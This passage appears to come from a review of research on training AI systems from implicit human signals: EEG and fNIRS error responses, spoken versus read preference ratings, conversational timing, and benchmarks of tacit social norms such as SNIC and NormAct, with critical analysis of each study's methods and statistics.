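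A decoder trained on recordings from a game about catching a falling egg also worked on the maze, where it scored 0.81. Such transfer is useful because a developer can easily label the correct moves in a simple game but may not know them in the task the system has yet to learn. The result does not show that a decoder trained on one person's recordings would work on another's.

In the main experiment, the viewers watched 10 or 20 games that the researchers had generated beforehand, so they did not need to watch the program learn. The researchers used the decoded responses to build a reward function, then trained a new program with that function and the sparse reward for finishing the maze. It learned up to 2.25 times as fast as a program trained with the sparse reward alone. The brain-based reward faded as training went on, which limited the damage from decoding mistakes.

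In a breakdown covering twelve people, the decoder correctly classified an average of 73% of responses to wrong moves and 70% of responses to correct ones. If one move in five is wrong, the decoder will rightly flag about 15 of every 100 moves as errors and wrongly flag 24, so most of the moves it flags will be correct. A system can still learn from these flags if it sees enough examples, because the decoder is more likely to flag a wrong move than a correct one.

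The researchers also argued that brain signals are better than manual labels. They asked online workers to press one key for correct moves and another for wrong ones. They excluded workers who had labelled fewer than half of the moves, but the rest still identified only 53% of the wrong moves at the slowest speed. However, the comparison was between people in a laboratory and anonymous workers at home, and the labelling task required a key press every 1.5 seconds. It is therefore weak evidence about annotators who have time to read two answers and choose.

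The size of the response may also depend on how visible the error is. In the maze data, the decoder was right 77% of the time when the program moved to a wrong square and 72% when it wrongly stayed where it was. Xu and colleagues suggest that some errors matter more to viewers than others, but a wrong move may simply be easier to see than a missing one.

More recent work has moved from grids to robot arms. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, trained a simulated arm to pick up a can and carry it past obstacles. They used a public dataset of EEG recordings from 12 people who had watched a different robot make mistakes. The decoder was 70% to 90% accurate for most people. In the last third of training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts with the brain-based reward, 54% with a detailed hand-designed reward, and none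 with the sparse reward.

Nobody watched this arm while it learned. The researchers replayed the old brain recordings instead, and the paper does not explain how they chose which recording to play for each movement. If they played an "error" recording whenever the simulation rated a movement as bad, the reward was just the simulation's rating with noise added by the recording. If they did not match recordings to movements, it is unclear why the reward helped. A control with shuffled recordings would have helped settle this.

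The arm trained on brain signals took less direct routes than the arm trained with a hand-designed reward. The researchers suggest the first arm had learned people's unspoken preference for keeping well away from obstacles. But the 12 people had never seen these obstacles, so their brain recordings could not contain preferences about them.

The follow-up by Kim, Shin and Jang used the same recordings in a similar task and varied the weight of the brain signal:

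| Weight $\alpha$ | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (sparse reward only) | 22% | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.86 |

The arm had the fewest collisions with the largest weight, but also the fewest successes. The formula helps explain this because it gives the arm a small reward for every movement that does not look like an error, whether or not the arm gets closer to the goal. The simulated car that learned from drivers' pulses failed similarly when it stayed safe by barely moving. But results varied so widely between runs that the differences in collisions may be due to chance.

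For each of the 12 people, the researchers trained a decoder on data from the other 11. For nearly all 12, learning was faster than with the sparse reward, which suggests that a decoder for error-related potentials can work on people whose data it wasn't trained on. The doubts about replayed recordings apply here too.

The brain can respond to an error only after the person sees it, which is too late for a self-driving car. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) therefore trains a program to predict the EEG response from images of the road and uses the prediction as part of the reward. Like gaze predicted from text, the predicted response can help a system use its input better, but it adds no information about a particular viewer beyond what is in the images.

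### Blood flow and the problem of new people

NEURO-LOOP, a project at Tufts University, uses fNIRS to detect how well a system is performing. Santaniello and colleagues recorded brain activity from 25 people as they watched or controlled a robot arm, a lunar lander and the game Flappy Bird. When people only watched, the researchers made the system fail on purpose, so they knew when its actions were good, poor or very bad.

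The researchers measured the decoder with the F1 score, which balances the share of cases a classifier finds against the share of its detections that are correct. The score averaged 0.67 for distinguishing good from poor performance, where chance was 0.50, and 0.46 for distinguishing three levels, where chance was 0.33. These scores are for people whose other recordings were in the training data. For new people, the two-level score averaged 0.49 across the six combinations of task and role, which is no better than guessing. It rose to about 0.55 when the researchers added a fifth of the new person's data.

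The drop also raises doubts about the higher scores. Each segment lasted five to seven seconds and started only one or two seconds after the one before, so neighbouring segments shared most of their data. If neighbouring segments were split between the training and test data, the decoder could have recognised part of the recording without detecting any reaction to the system's performance. Performance labels also stayed the same for long periods, so the decoder might have predicted them from a slow drift in blood flow alone.

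The 2025 study did not use the signals to train any system. In *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot using recorded movements and decoded brain signals from sessions in which 21 people watched or controlled the robot arm. Again, nobody watched the simulated robot as it learned.

Adding the signal to the reward, as in the EEG studies, made little or no difference. It helped more when the researchers used it to adjust Q-values, the robot's estimates of how much reward will eventually follow an action. The gain shrank as they deliberately made the decoder's output less accurate, so it depended on correct decoding.

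But "correct" meant agreement with a near-optimal robot controller. The researchers acknowledge that their labels may not reflect what the participants thought of the robot. If someone preferred a slower movement that was labeled an error, the decoder would be trained to treat that person's approval as a sign of failure. The experiment shows that a robot can learn from noisy information about good performance, but the researchers had that information before they recorded anyone's brain activity.

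### Brain signals from people judging answers

Harada and Oseki (2025), in *Cognitive Feedback*, applied EEG to language models. They used earlier recordings of 12 people reading about 400 sentences from film reviews. The researchers paired positive sentences with neutral or negative ones and trained Llama 3 8B to pick the positive sentence, with or without the EEG data for each word:

| Input | Accuracy |
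|---|---|
| Text | 79.3% |
| Text and EEG | 82.9% |
| Text and random noise | 75.4% |

They then used the decoder's choices to train GPT-2 with DPO. The model learned to write more positive reviews, about as well as a version trained on human ratings of the same sentences.

A "preferred" sentence in this study was a positive one. Readers judged each sentence's sentiment, not whether they liked it, and someone can enjoy a scathing review of a bad film. The labels also came from an older dataset, so they didn't depend on who read the sentences. In principle, a good enough language model could work them out from the text.

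EEG may therefore have helped a weak model read the text without revealing anything about a reader's preferences. Noise of the same size made the model worse, so extra input alone was not responsible. The EEG data may still have reflected simple properties of the words, because the researchers averaged the signal over the time each reader's eyes spent on a word, which depends on the word's length and rarity.

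Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, came closer to measuring preferences. Ten people each looked at 130 AI-generated images and pressed a button to mark each one as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A decoder predicted these ratings with 80.7% accuracy from EEG recorded before the button press. Many of the prompts tested whether the image generator could follow exact instructions, such as showing seven ice cubes and three coins, so the decoder may have partly detected people noticing errors.

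The researchers then built a system that rewrote the prompt and made a new image, up to five times, whenever the decoder detected dissatisfaction. With GPT-4o as the image generator, the share of satisfactory images rose from 65% to 92%. The researchers did not compare this system with one that rewrote prompts without EEG, so the improvement may have come entirely from the extra attempts.

Zhang and colleagues want to help people who cannot speak or press a button, such as some people with motor neurone disease. For them, a brain signal would be useful even if it carried no more information than a click. However, all ten participants were healthy, and the decoder needed their button presses as training data.

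The study also discarded data that could have shown whether EEG adds information that a click lacks. Participants rated each image twice in quick succession, and the researchers removed images whose two ratings differed. If the EEG from the first viewing had predicted which ratings would change, it would have revealed doubt that the first click did not show.

*VLFEEDBACK-EEG*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, is the first dataset to combine EEG with preference judgements of answers from models that process both images and text. Twenty-one people compared pairs of answers while researchers recorded their brain activity. Real EEG predicted preferences better than noise did, and it was more closely related to human labels than to labels from an AI system. But adding EEG to existing reward models did not improve them.

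These two results are compatible. Suppose a reward model picks the preferred answer in 70 of 100 pairs and an EEG decoder picks it in 58. The decoder does better than chance, but if it is right mainly on the easy pairs the reward model already gets right, adding it to the reward model gains nothing. A signal that beats noise contains some information about preferences, but to pass the added-information test, it must contain information that the text and the label do not. EEG did not even improve on what a reward model could infer without the label.

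The negative result does not prove that the extra information is absent. Twenty-one people provide little data for such a noisy signal, and the researchers describe their method of combining the two sources as exploratory. Even a positive result would not have shown whether EEG adds anything to the click, because they were trying to predict the click itself.

### Legal protection of neural data

Some governments have begun to protect brain data specifically. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information drawn from it, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, a maker of EEG headsets, to delete a former senator's data. In 2024, Colorado and California added neural data to the sensitive information covered by their privacy laws. Colorado requires companies to get consent, but only for neural data used to identify people, and its law does not cover people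 acting as employees. California's law covers workers, but it mainly gives them the right to limit how a company uses the data. The European Union's data protection law does not mention neural data by name. The EU ban on inferring emotions at work would probably apply to a company that decoded its annotators' satisfaction from EEG, but it may not apply to error-related potentials, since noticing a mistake is not obviously an emotion.

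International recommendations are broader but not binding. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, called on governments and companies in 2019 to safeguard personal brain data. In a recommendation adopted in November 2025, UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, called for explicit consent and warned against using neurotechnology to monitor workers' productivity. Meaningful consent is harder to give for a brain recording than for a click, because annotators cannot choose which reactions to reveal, and a later decoder may extract information that nobody could when they agreed.

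## The same words read and heard

Every voice assistant already has the microphone needed to record someone's voice. Yet developers mostly train language models on the judgements of people who read answers, even when users will hear them.

Learning from text alone can lose information about preferences in two ways. An annotator may read an answer that users will hear, and approve a list of twelve steps that nobody could follow by ear. A user may also reply aloud, and the system may save only the words. Playing answers to annotators solves the first problem, even if they respond with a click. Solving the second requires analysing the sound of the user's voice.

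Spoken words carry prosody, which *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?* (Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) defines as everything audible in speech apart from the features that identify its vowels and consonants. Its main components are pitch, tempo, pauses and loudness. Suppose a voice assistant proposes a 6 a.m. flight and the user says, "That's fine." The transcript is the same however the user says it. If they say it quickly and with a falling pitch, they probably accept the flight. If they pause first and draw out "fine", they would probably rather leave later. If they stress "that's", they may be objecting to something else the assistant proposed.

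### An experiment with identical answers

In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) tested whether people prefer the same answers when they hear them as when they read them. They took 100 exchanges, each with two answers to the same prompt, from PRISM, a public dataset of chatbot conversations. A speech program read both answers aloud in a neutral voice.

The researchers analysed the ratings of 94 people in the United States, 48 of whom read the answers and 46 of whom listened. Each person judged up to 20 pairs. They read the conversation so far, read or heard the two answers one after the other, and rated each from 1 to 100 on a slider that showed no numbers. They then chose a winner or declared a tie. Listeners had to play each answer to the end at least once. Each answer received about nine ratings in each medium.

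For each prompt, the researchers averaged the ratings and counted the answer with the higher average as the winner. Readers and listeners chose the same winner for 53 of the 100 prompts, about as many as expected by chance.

| | Readers | Listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of one person's rating | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Reliability of the average of about nine ratings | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Average rating gap when people declared a winner | 41.7 | 27.9 |
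| Median rating gap when people declared a winner | 34 | 20 |
| Rise in rating for the same increase in length | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| Average time per pair | 79 seconds | 136 seconds |

Reliability here is the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in ratings that comes from the answers rather than from differences between raters or chance. The differences in reliability between the two media could easily be due to chance.

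Longer answers received higher ratings from both readers and listeners, but the effect was about 40% larger for readers. The evidence for this difference is borderline (p = 0.045), but it is plausible because readers can see at a glance that an answer is long and then skim it, while listeners have to hear all of it.

A developer who converted ratings into pairwise labels and counted gaps under 25 points as ties would discard more than half of the winners that listeners picked, but fewer than half of those that readers picked. Response time would also be harder to use as a measure of listeners' preference strength, because much of it is playback.

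The prompts on which readers and listeners disagreed most suggest why the medium might matter. When someone asked for an interesting fact about fish, one answer gave three facts and the other one. Readers preferred three facts, by 82 points to 48, and listeners preferred one, by 91 to 58. In another pair, a film recommendation ended with a stretch of invented dialogue. Readers rated it about the same as the alternative, but listeners, who could not skip the dialogue, rated it 34 to the alternative's 75. These are among the most extreme of 100 cases, so the differences would probably be smaller if the experiment were repeated.

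### How much of the disagreement is noise

Two panels of readers would not always choose the same winners either, so the 53% figure means little without an estimate of agreement within one medium. If the rating differences from two panels follow a bell curve and have a correlation of $\rho$, the panels choose the same winner with probability

$$P(\text{same winner}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}.$$

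If the reported reliabilities of 0.74 and 0.81 apply to these differences, two panels of readers would agree on about 76% of prompts and two panels of listeners on about 80%. A panel of readers and a panel of listeners with the same underlying preferences would agree on about 78%. By this standard, the observed agreement of 53% between readers and listeners is strong evidence that the medium changes what people prefer.

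However, those reliabilities are for ratings of single answers, so they overstate how reliably a panel picks the better of two answers. If both answers to one prompt deserve about 85 points and both answers to another deserve about 55, raters could agree closely on all four scores and still choose each winner more or less at random.

Broukhim and colleagues report a more direct check on 30 of the prompts, in which they repeatedly split each panel into random halves and compared the winners. The halves agreed 54% of the time for readers and 56% for listeners, but each half had only about four or five ratings per answer. Adjusting for this with the Spearman-Brown formula, a standard correction for panel size, gives about 58% agreement between two full panels of readers and 61% between two of listeners. If readers and listeners had identical preferences, their panels would agree about 59% of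 the time. The observed agreement was 53%, with a margin of error of about ten points either way, so by this estimate the result is compatible with the medium having no effect on preferences.

This second estimate is probably too low for the full set, because ratings on those 30 prompts were less reliable than ratings on all 100. The true figure for panels with identical preferences is therefore likely between 59% and 78%. The ratings are public, so anyone could narrow this range by repeating the split on all 100 prompts.

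Agreement between readers and listeners rose steadily as the researchers removed prompts with small rating gaps. Noise would produce this pattern, since a few points can reverse a close result, but so would a small but real effect of the medium.

Two other results are better evidence of a real effect. First, a statistical model fitted the ratings much better when it allowed the effect of the medium to differ between prompts. Some of those differences could be in how strongly the two groups preferred the same answer, so the better fit does not show how many winners changed. Second, the winner differed between media on 68% of the prompts that made sense only with the preceding conversation, compared with 35% of the others. Noise alone would reverse at most about half of the winners. But the researchers explored dependence on context as one of several possible explanations, and only 40 prompts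 depended on it.

### Other voices and spoken context

The flat synthetic voice might have made the answers seem more alike and so narrowed listeners' rating gaps. To test this, Broukhim and colleagues had 48 new listeners rate the answers to 30 prompts in one of three other voices. The gaps stayed about as narrow with two of the voices, but averaged 36.7 points with the most expressive one, compared with 29.3 for the original voice and 41.4 for readers. The most expressive voice varied in pitch almost twice as much as the original, but it also spoke faster and came from a different program. The difference in gaps between it and the original voice was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

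In another follow-up, 45 people heard the earlier conversation as well as the answers. When one voice spoke both sides of the conversation, the average gap was 16.5 points, close to the 19.0 of people who had read the conversation and heard only the answers. Almost half of these listeners barely varied their ratings, which automatically makes gaps smaller, but the gaps were still narrow among the half of the group who took more time over each pair. When each side had its own voice, the average gap was 29.1, close to the readers' 31.9. Monotonous presentation may therefore explain part of the difference between readers and listeners. All of the voices were synthetic, and the answers had all been written for reading.

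### Training on listeners' choices

Cho, Jedema and colleagues (2024), in *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models*, had already trained models on the choices of people who listened. They first asked people to rate GPT-4's answers to 80 prompts, presented as text or speech, on scales from 0 to 2. Scores for relevance, helpfulness and accuracy hardly differed between text and speech. But the average score for length fell from 1.70 in text to 1.44 in speech, and for amount of information from 1.72 to 1.59. Most of the low scores came from people who found an answer too long or thought it contained too much information. These averages cover all the prompts, so they are less sensitive to noise on single pairs than the 53% figure.

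The researchers then collected preferences on about 20,000 pairs of answers that annotators could only hear. They used these preferences to train two open models with 7 billion parameters each, OLMo and Falcon. They also wrote instructions and examples for spoken answers based on advice for radio journalists, such as keeping sentences simple and avoiding too many names and numbers.

In listening tests on 60 prompts, models with both the DPO training and the instructions won or tied about three quarters of comparisons with the original models. They also beat models with the instructions alone, by 19 percentage points for OLMo and 10 for Falcon, so training on the listeners' choices helped beyond the radio advice. Brevity was only part of the improvement. OLMo's average answer shrank from 211 words to 96, but Falcon's grew from 45 to 51 and became easier to follow.

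The experiment shows that training a model on listeners' choices can improve its spoken answers. The researchers did not train a model on readers' judgements of the same 20,000 pairs, so they could not measure how much worse its answers would have been. The experiment changed only the wording of the answers, not the voice that spoke them.

### Interruptions and silences

People talking to a machine also react by cutting in, hesitating or falling silent. Some newer voice systems are full-duplex, meaning they can listen and speak at the same time, so timing is part of their behaviour. In *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions*, Wu, Mazaré and colleagues (2025) trained one such system, Moshi, on a large collection of conversations with its users.

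The researchers transcribed what users said, noted when each word was spoken, and deleted the audio for privacy. A language model then searched the transcripts for poor replies, while a program checked the timing. If Moshi had talked over a user, the preferred reply in the new training pair began after the user finished. If Moshi had stayed silent too long, the preferred reply was an answer. A speech program recreated the users' side with the original timing but without their tone of voice.

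The researchers trained Moshi on several selections of these pairs with a variant of DPO:

| Pairs used in training | Number of pairs | Correct answers | Safety score | Words before a long pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.1% | 70.9 | 21 |
| Poor content only | 30,045 | 36.7% | 67.7 | 27 |
| Moshi interrupts | 16,177 | 37.2% | 70.1 | 26 |
| Moshi stays silent | 72,223 | 39.4% | 77.2 | 89 |
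| Final selection | 93,490 | 39.2% | 77.8 | 51 |

The pairs about silence helped most, but they were also the most numerous. Each contrasted a complete answer with saying nothing, so they taught Moshi to talk. It spoke about four times as many words before a long pause. The researchers reduced the share of these pairs in the final selection.

This method used users' timing to tell when they had finished speaking, not whether they liked an answer. The preferences came from a language model and fixed rules. The people who later compared the trained model with the original too read transcripts of what users had heard. They preferred the trained model in conversations of about 30 seconds, but results for longer conversations were mixed.

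Later systems also learn to handle interruptions and pauses without treating them as judgments. *ASPIRin* (Hsiao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used rule-based rewards to train a model when to speak and when to stay silent. *SteerDuplex* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the share of correct responses after an interruption from 72.5% to 82.5%. In simulated conversations with pauses, the system cut in 9% of the time, down from 26.5%.

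Interruptions are often not complaints. To generate training conversations, *Hierarchical Acoustic-Semantic Modeling* (2026) gives simulated users five motives for interrupting: correcting a mistake, asking for more depth, changing the subject, reacting emotionally and being impatient. In *SpokenUS* (2026), a simulated user cuts in with "Uh-huh" to show that they understand and the assistant can go on. Silence is also ambiguous. *HiPLEX* (2026) notes that a short gap can mean that someone has finished or is still thinking.

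Some researchers have used emotion as a reward. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) gives a reply +1, 0 or −1 depending on whether the user's next emotion is positive, neutral or negative, then compares that reply with other possible replies. But the user was simulated, so the method did not have to infer a real person's feelings from their voice, which may be as hard as inferring them from a face.

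### Whether tone adds to the transcript

Tone carries some information that words lack. Yadavalli and colleagues measured this information in bits, with the same kind of calculation as the added-information test, but for sarcasm and emotion instead of preference. They trained programs to classify single sentences from either recordings or transcripts. Recordings gave about 0.20 bits more information than transcripts about whether a line from a television comedy was sarcastic, and 0.46 bits more about the emotion in a sentence from a podcast. In both cases, the recording gave more than ten times as much information as the transcript.

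These ratios would probably shrink in a real conversation. The programs received one sentence at a time, and the researchers expect earlier sentences to make the text much more informative. The text classifiers were versions of GPT-2, so a stronger language model might also detect more sarcasm from the words alone.

In *Hear2Act*, Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) tested whether tone helps an assistant make better decisions. In each of 480 scenarios, an assistant has to find the best of 11 options for a simulated user with three unstated needs. One user wants a cheap flight and prefers to travel during the day. When the assistant suggests a night flight, the user either states the preference or, in a hesitant synthetic voice, says only "That could work..." The second reply does not reveal what is wrong, but it gives the assistant a reason to keep asking.

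These are the average success rates of two models that can process audio:

| Information given to the assistant | Need stated in words | Need only hinted at by tone |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 52.3% | 14.3% |
| Transcript and recording | 49.8% | 15.1% |
| Transcript and the model's own written note on whether the user was satisfied | 51.1% | 39.6% |
| Transcript and the correct note | 50.0% | 40.5% |

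Tone added nothing when users stated their need. When they did not, the recording alone barely helped, even though one of the models could tell satisfied from unsatisfied replies with 85% accuracy when asked directly. Performance improved only when the model first wrote down its impression and then used that note to choose its next step. In *The Role of Prosody in Spoken Question Answering*, Chi, de Seyssel and Schluter (2025) similarly found that models could make some use of prosody alone but relied mainly on words when they had both.

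The rise from 14.3% to 39.6% may not come entirely from tone. Liu and colleagues did not test a model that wrote the same kind of note from the transcript alone, and writing a note might have helped by itself. In a separate test, they gave five text-only models notes of varying accuracy. The success rate was 34.8% without a note, 53.3% when every note described the user as unsatisfied, and 68.1% when the notes were correct. The constant note contained no information about the user but produced more than half of the improvement, probably by discouraging the assistant from settling too early. The remaining 15 points depended on accurate information about each reply.

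The researchers also guaranteed that tone would be informative in the simulation, because they decided when the user would sound hesitant. Real users may hesitate because they are distracted, or sound cheerful out of politeness.

Written notes might also ease the privacy problem that led Wu and colleagues to delete their users' voices. *VowelPrompt* (2026) adds a written description of each vowel's pitch, loudness and length to the transcript, which helps a language model recognise emotions better than the transcript alone. A developer could keep these descriptions and delete the recordings. Testing whether they improve preference learning would require training a system on real users' conversations with and without them, and asking those users which version they preferred.

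## Social norms that nobody states

People rarely state most of the rules they expect others to follow. Someone who asks a household robot to fetch a ball doesn't add that it should stay out of the guest's bedroom. If the annotators who helped train the robot's language model only compared written answers, they may never have had a reason to reject one for breaking that rule. A user's tone of voice can reveal that an assistant has broken such a rule, but only afterward.

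### What makes a norm tacit

A tacit norm is a rule of conduct that people follow and expect others to follow but seldom state. *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab et al., 2026) describes a social norm as a combination of two beliefs, one about what others do and the other about what they expect of us. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri made this distinction central to the study of norms. Commuters who all carry umbrellas on a wet morning share a habit but not a norm, because nobody would reproach a commuter for not carrying one.

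A personal preference, unlike a norm, needs no agreement from others. Someone who likes the window seat on a train does not think a stranger wrong for liking the aisle. Laws differ from tacit norms because legislatures write them down and courts enforce them, though the same rule can be both a law and a norm. A norm is not tacit just because one instruction omits it. A manager who asks for a report may not mention the firm's confidentiality policy, but an assistant could look it up in the staff handbook.

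The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was a face, which people can recognise among thousands without being able to say how. Some norms are like this. People in a lift keep their distance from strangers, but few could give the distance in centimetres or say how it changes when someone else gets in. Other norms, such as not using a stranger's toothbrush, are easy to state but go unsaid because they are obvious.

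### The case that text leaves norms out

The argument's premise is that people rarely write down norms that everyone already follows, so a language model has little chance of encountering them in text. Abrams and colleagues give the example of the rule against using someone else's toothbrush, which hardly anyone states.

The main objection is that people write a great deal about norms, especially when someone breaks one. Novels, advice columns and complaints about neighbours are full of evidence about what people expect. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) measured how well language models have learned such norms. They used ratings from 555 Americans, who had each judged 50 of 555 situations, such as laughing at a job interview, from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). GPT-4.5's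 predictions of the average rating for each situation were off by 0.68 points on average, closer than the ratings of any participant. Three later models came closer than at least 96% of participants, even with their predictions rounded to whole numbers.

The comparison favours the models, because the researchers asked them to estimate the average rating but asked people for their own view. Someone who dislikes kissing at the cinema counts as inaccurate even if they know that most people don't mind. The models also tended to make the same mistakes. Participants gave reading in church 6.4 points, probably because they thought of hymns and prayers, but GPT-4.5 predicted 2.7. Even so, its predictions explained 89% of the variation in average ratings. It is therefore hard to argue that everyday norms are missing from text, at least for the United States.

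Annotators react only to the answers they are shown. If two answers both suggest phoning a bereaved colleague at home about a deadline, a choice between them cannot record that both are wrong. But when only one answer breaks a norm, an annotator's choice can convey the norm even if the annotator could not put it into words. Similarly, Polanyi noted that witnesses who cannot describe a face can often reconstruct it by choosing from pictures of noses and mouths.

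Text feedback may already have taught models some norms. *Measuring Social Norms of Large Language Models* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tested models with 12,383 school questions on subjects such as law, culture and language use. The version of Llama 2 trained with human feedback scored 84.2%, far above the version without it. However, that training also included example conversations, which probably helped the model answer in the required format. Many of the questions, such as which of four sentences states a fact, also have little to do with tacit norms.

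The last premise is that rating a system's words does not show how it behaves in a particular place. An annotator may approve of "I'll fetch the ball" without knowing that the ball is in someone's bedroom. A written description of the house could supply that fact, but only if its writer notices that the bedroom matters. Strimling and colleagues named both the behaviour and the place in every question, so the models did not have to notice that the place mattered.

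Models find pictures only slightly harder than text when a question draws attention to the norm. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) tested five models on situations in which people kept or broke one of five norms. GPT-4o answered 98.75% of the questions correctly from text and 92.5% from images. Applying a norm when nobody asks about it is a harder test.

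### Norms behind an ambiguous request

Abrams and colleagues built such a test entirely from text. In SNIC (Situated Norms in Context), someone makes a request that could refer to several objects, and a norm indicates which one they mean. For example, Jordan might ask Taylor for "the mug" when one clean mug and two dirty ones are nearby. Jordan presumably wants the clean one if cooking and a dirty one if washing up.

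The researchers wrote 120 scenes and showed them to 210 people. They kept the 51 scenes in which the object they expected got the most votes or tied for the most, then used a program to vary the objects and settings, which produced 9,000 questions. The questions cover seven norms and two conflicts between norms, such as whether to deal with a hazard before dirty items.

GPT-4.1, the best of twelve models, chose the expected object 57.0% of the time. Describing the scene precisely in a logical language raised this rate only to 59.6%, but adding a list of the norms raised it to 99.6%. With the list, the average for all twelve models rose from 44.1% to 70.5%. Abrams and colleagues conclude that the models lack strong knowledge of implicit norms but can follow them once they are stated.

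GPT-4.1's 57% may instead reflect requests that really were ambiguous. Even in the 51 selected scenes, people chose only the expected object in about half of their responses, and in another third they chose it together with others. Their agreement beyond chance was low for every norm. The jump to 99.6% may show only that the model had learned which interpretation the researchers wanted, because a list that includes "in a cleaning task, you should clean items that are dirty" nearly gives away the answer.

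### Reaching the goal and breaking the norm

*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests how models act rather than how they interpret. It uses 550 simulated scenes, fifty for each of eleven everyday tasks. A model receives a first-person picture of the scene and an ordinary goal, such as reaching a bin across the road, and responds with a series of actions. It can reach every goal either by keeping a norm (using the crosswalk) or by breaking it (walking straight across). The researchers scored separately whether the model reached the goal and whether it kept the norm.

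GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each attempted every scene once at each of three levels of guidance, for 1,650 trials per level. Without guidance, they reached the goal in 67.4% of trials, kept the norm in 24.7% and did both in 20.3%. They reached the goal but broke the norm in 779 of these trials, almost half.

A general reminder, such as "please follow traffic rules", raised the share of trials in which they kept the norm to 43.9%. Stating the specific rule raised it to 63.8%. The share in which they did both rose to 34.5% and then 50.6%. The effect varied greatly between tasks:

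| Norm | Kept without guidance | With a general reminder | With the rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the crosswalk | 37.3% | 42.7% | 38.7% |
| Wait in the queue | 9.3% | 35.3% | 32.0% |
| Don't interrupt a conversation | 68.7% | 74.0% | 92.7% |
| Give way to someone in your path | 38.0% | 90.0% | 97.0% |
| Go up to people before talking to them | 33.3% | 31.3% | 74.7% |
| Turn off the tap | 21.3% | 56.7% | 53.3% |
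| Put the mop back | 0.0% | 10.7% | 50.0% |
| Wash the bowl you used | 0.0% | 0.0% | 42.7% |
| Stay out of a private bedroom | 0.7% | 16.7% | 71.3% |
| Don't take a friend's things without asking | 56.0% | 93.3% | 100.0% |
| Offer an older person the seat first | 7.3% | 32.0% | 49.3% |

The models failed for different reasons. Stating the crosswalk rule hardly helped, so the models probably had trouble finding or following the route. The norms about the mop and the bowl require an extra action after the goal is reached, but a trial ended as soon as the model judged the task complete. A model may know that people wash up after eating and still treat a request to eat bread as complete once the bread is gone. Models could also keep some norms by doing nothing, for example by never going near the toy in someone else's path. The share of trials in which a model both reached the goal and kept the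 norm is therefore a better measure of success than the share in which it kept the norm.

To find out what kind of information helps, the researchers tried three more kinds of guidance with Gemini 3 Pro:

| Guidance for Gemini 3 Pro | Goal reached | Norm kept | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| General reminder | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| Rule stated | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |
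| Description of relevant facts in the scene | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| Five norms retrieved from a database | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| Hint from a second model | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |

The scene description gave facts that were already visible, such as a marked crossing between the robot and the bin. It tripled the share of trials in which Gemini followed the norm, while general norms from a database of more than 150,000 entries made little difference. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the main weakness is recognising which details of a scene make a norm relevant, not knowledge of the norms.

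This conclusion is plausible, but the comparison makes the evidence for it look stronger than it is. Some descriptions hinted at the norm as well as stating the facts. The bedroom description included an instruction to consider whether to enter even though the door was open. Nobody checked whether the five retrieved norms were relevant, and irrelevant norms would not help a robot even if it observed the scene well.

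The general reminder is better evidence that the models already knew many of the norms, because it described neither the scene nor the exact rule. But it also told the models that the person cared about norms, so without it a model might have noticed the bedroom and still given more weight to fetching the ball. The researchers' classification of errors favours the explanation that models did not notice that a norm applied. Failures to recognise the norm fell from 47.3% of trials without guidance to 12.5% with the rule stated, while failures to balance the norm against the goal rose from 6.8% to 21.9%. A language model assigned these labels. A researcher who could see the labels checked 120 of them and agreed with 97.

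The second model, NormPredictor, had learned to write hints from 1,100 generated pictures of the same eleven tasks. When it was given only the goal, without the picture, its hints still raised the share of norms kept from 21.6% to 36.7%, about half of the full gain. It could apparently predict many norms from the task alone. But these hints also misled Gemini, which achieved both goal and norm in only 15.8% of trials, fewer than with no hint.

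NormAct shows that current training leaves a gap between knowing norms and acting on them. It includes no human scores and doesn't compare models trained on different kinds of feedback, so it doesn't show that feedback on text causes the gap.

### Norms on video

Real scenes contain more distractions than simulated ones. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,853 questions about clips that people filmed from their own point of view. In one clip, a hiking companion is stuck in the mud, and the norm of helping conflicts with the norm of keeping a safe distance. The model chooses the most appropriate of five actions and the best reason for it. The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both right on 53.7% of questions, compared with 92.4% for people.

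Scores fell when models read a description of a clip instead of watching it. GPT-4o dropped from 39.8% to 21.0%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 45.3% to 30.7%. This suggests that text loses information about norms, although some of the drop may be due to the quality of the descriptions. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a weaker model, wrote them, and a person might have mentioned details that it left out.

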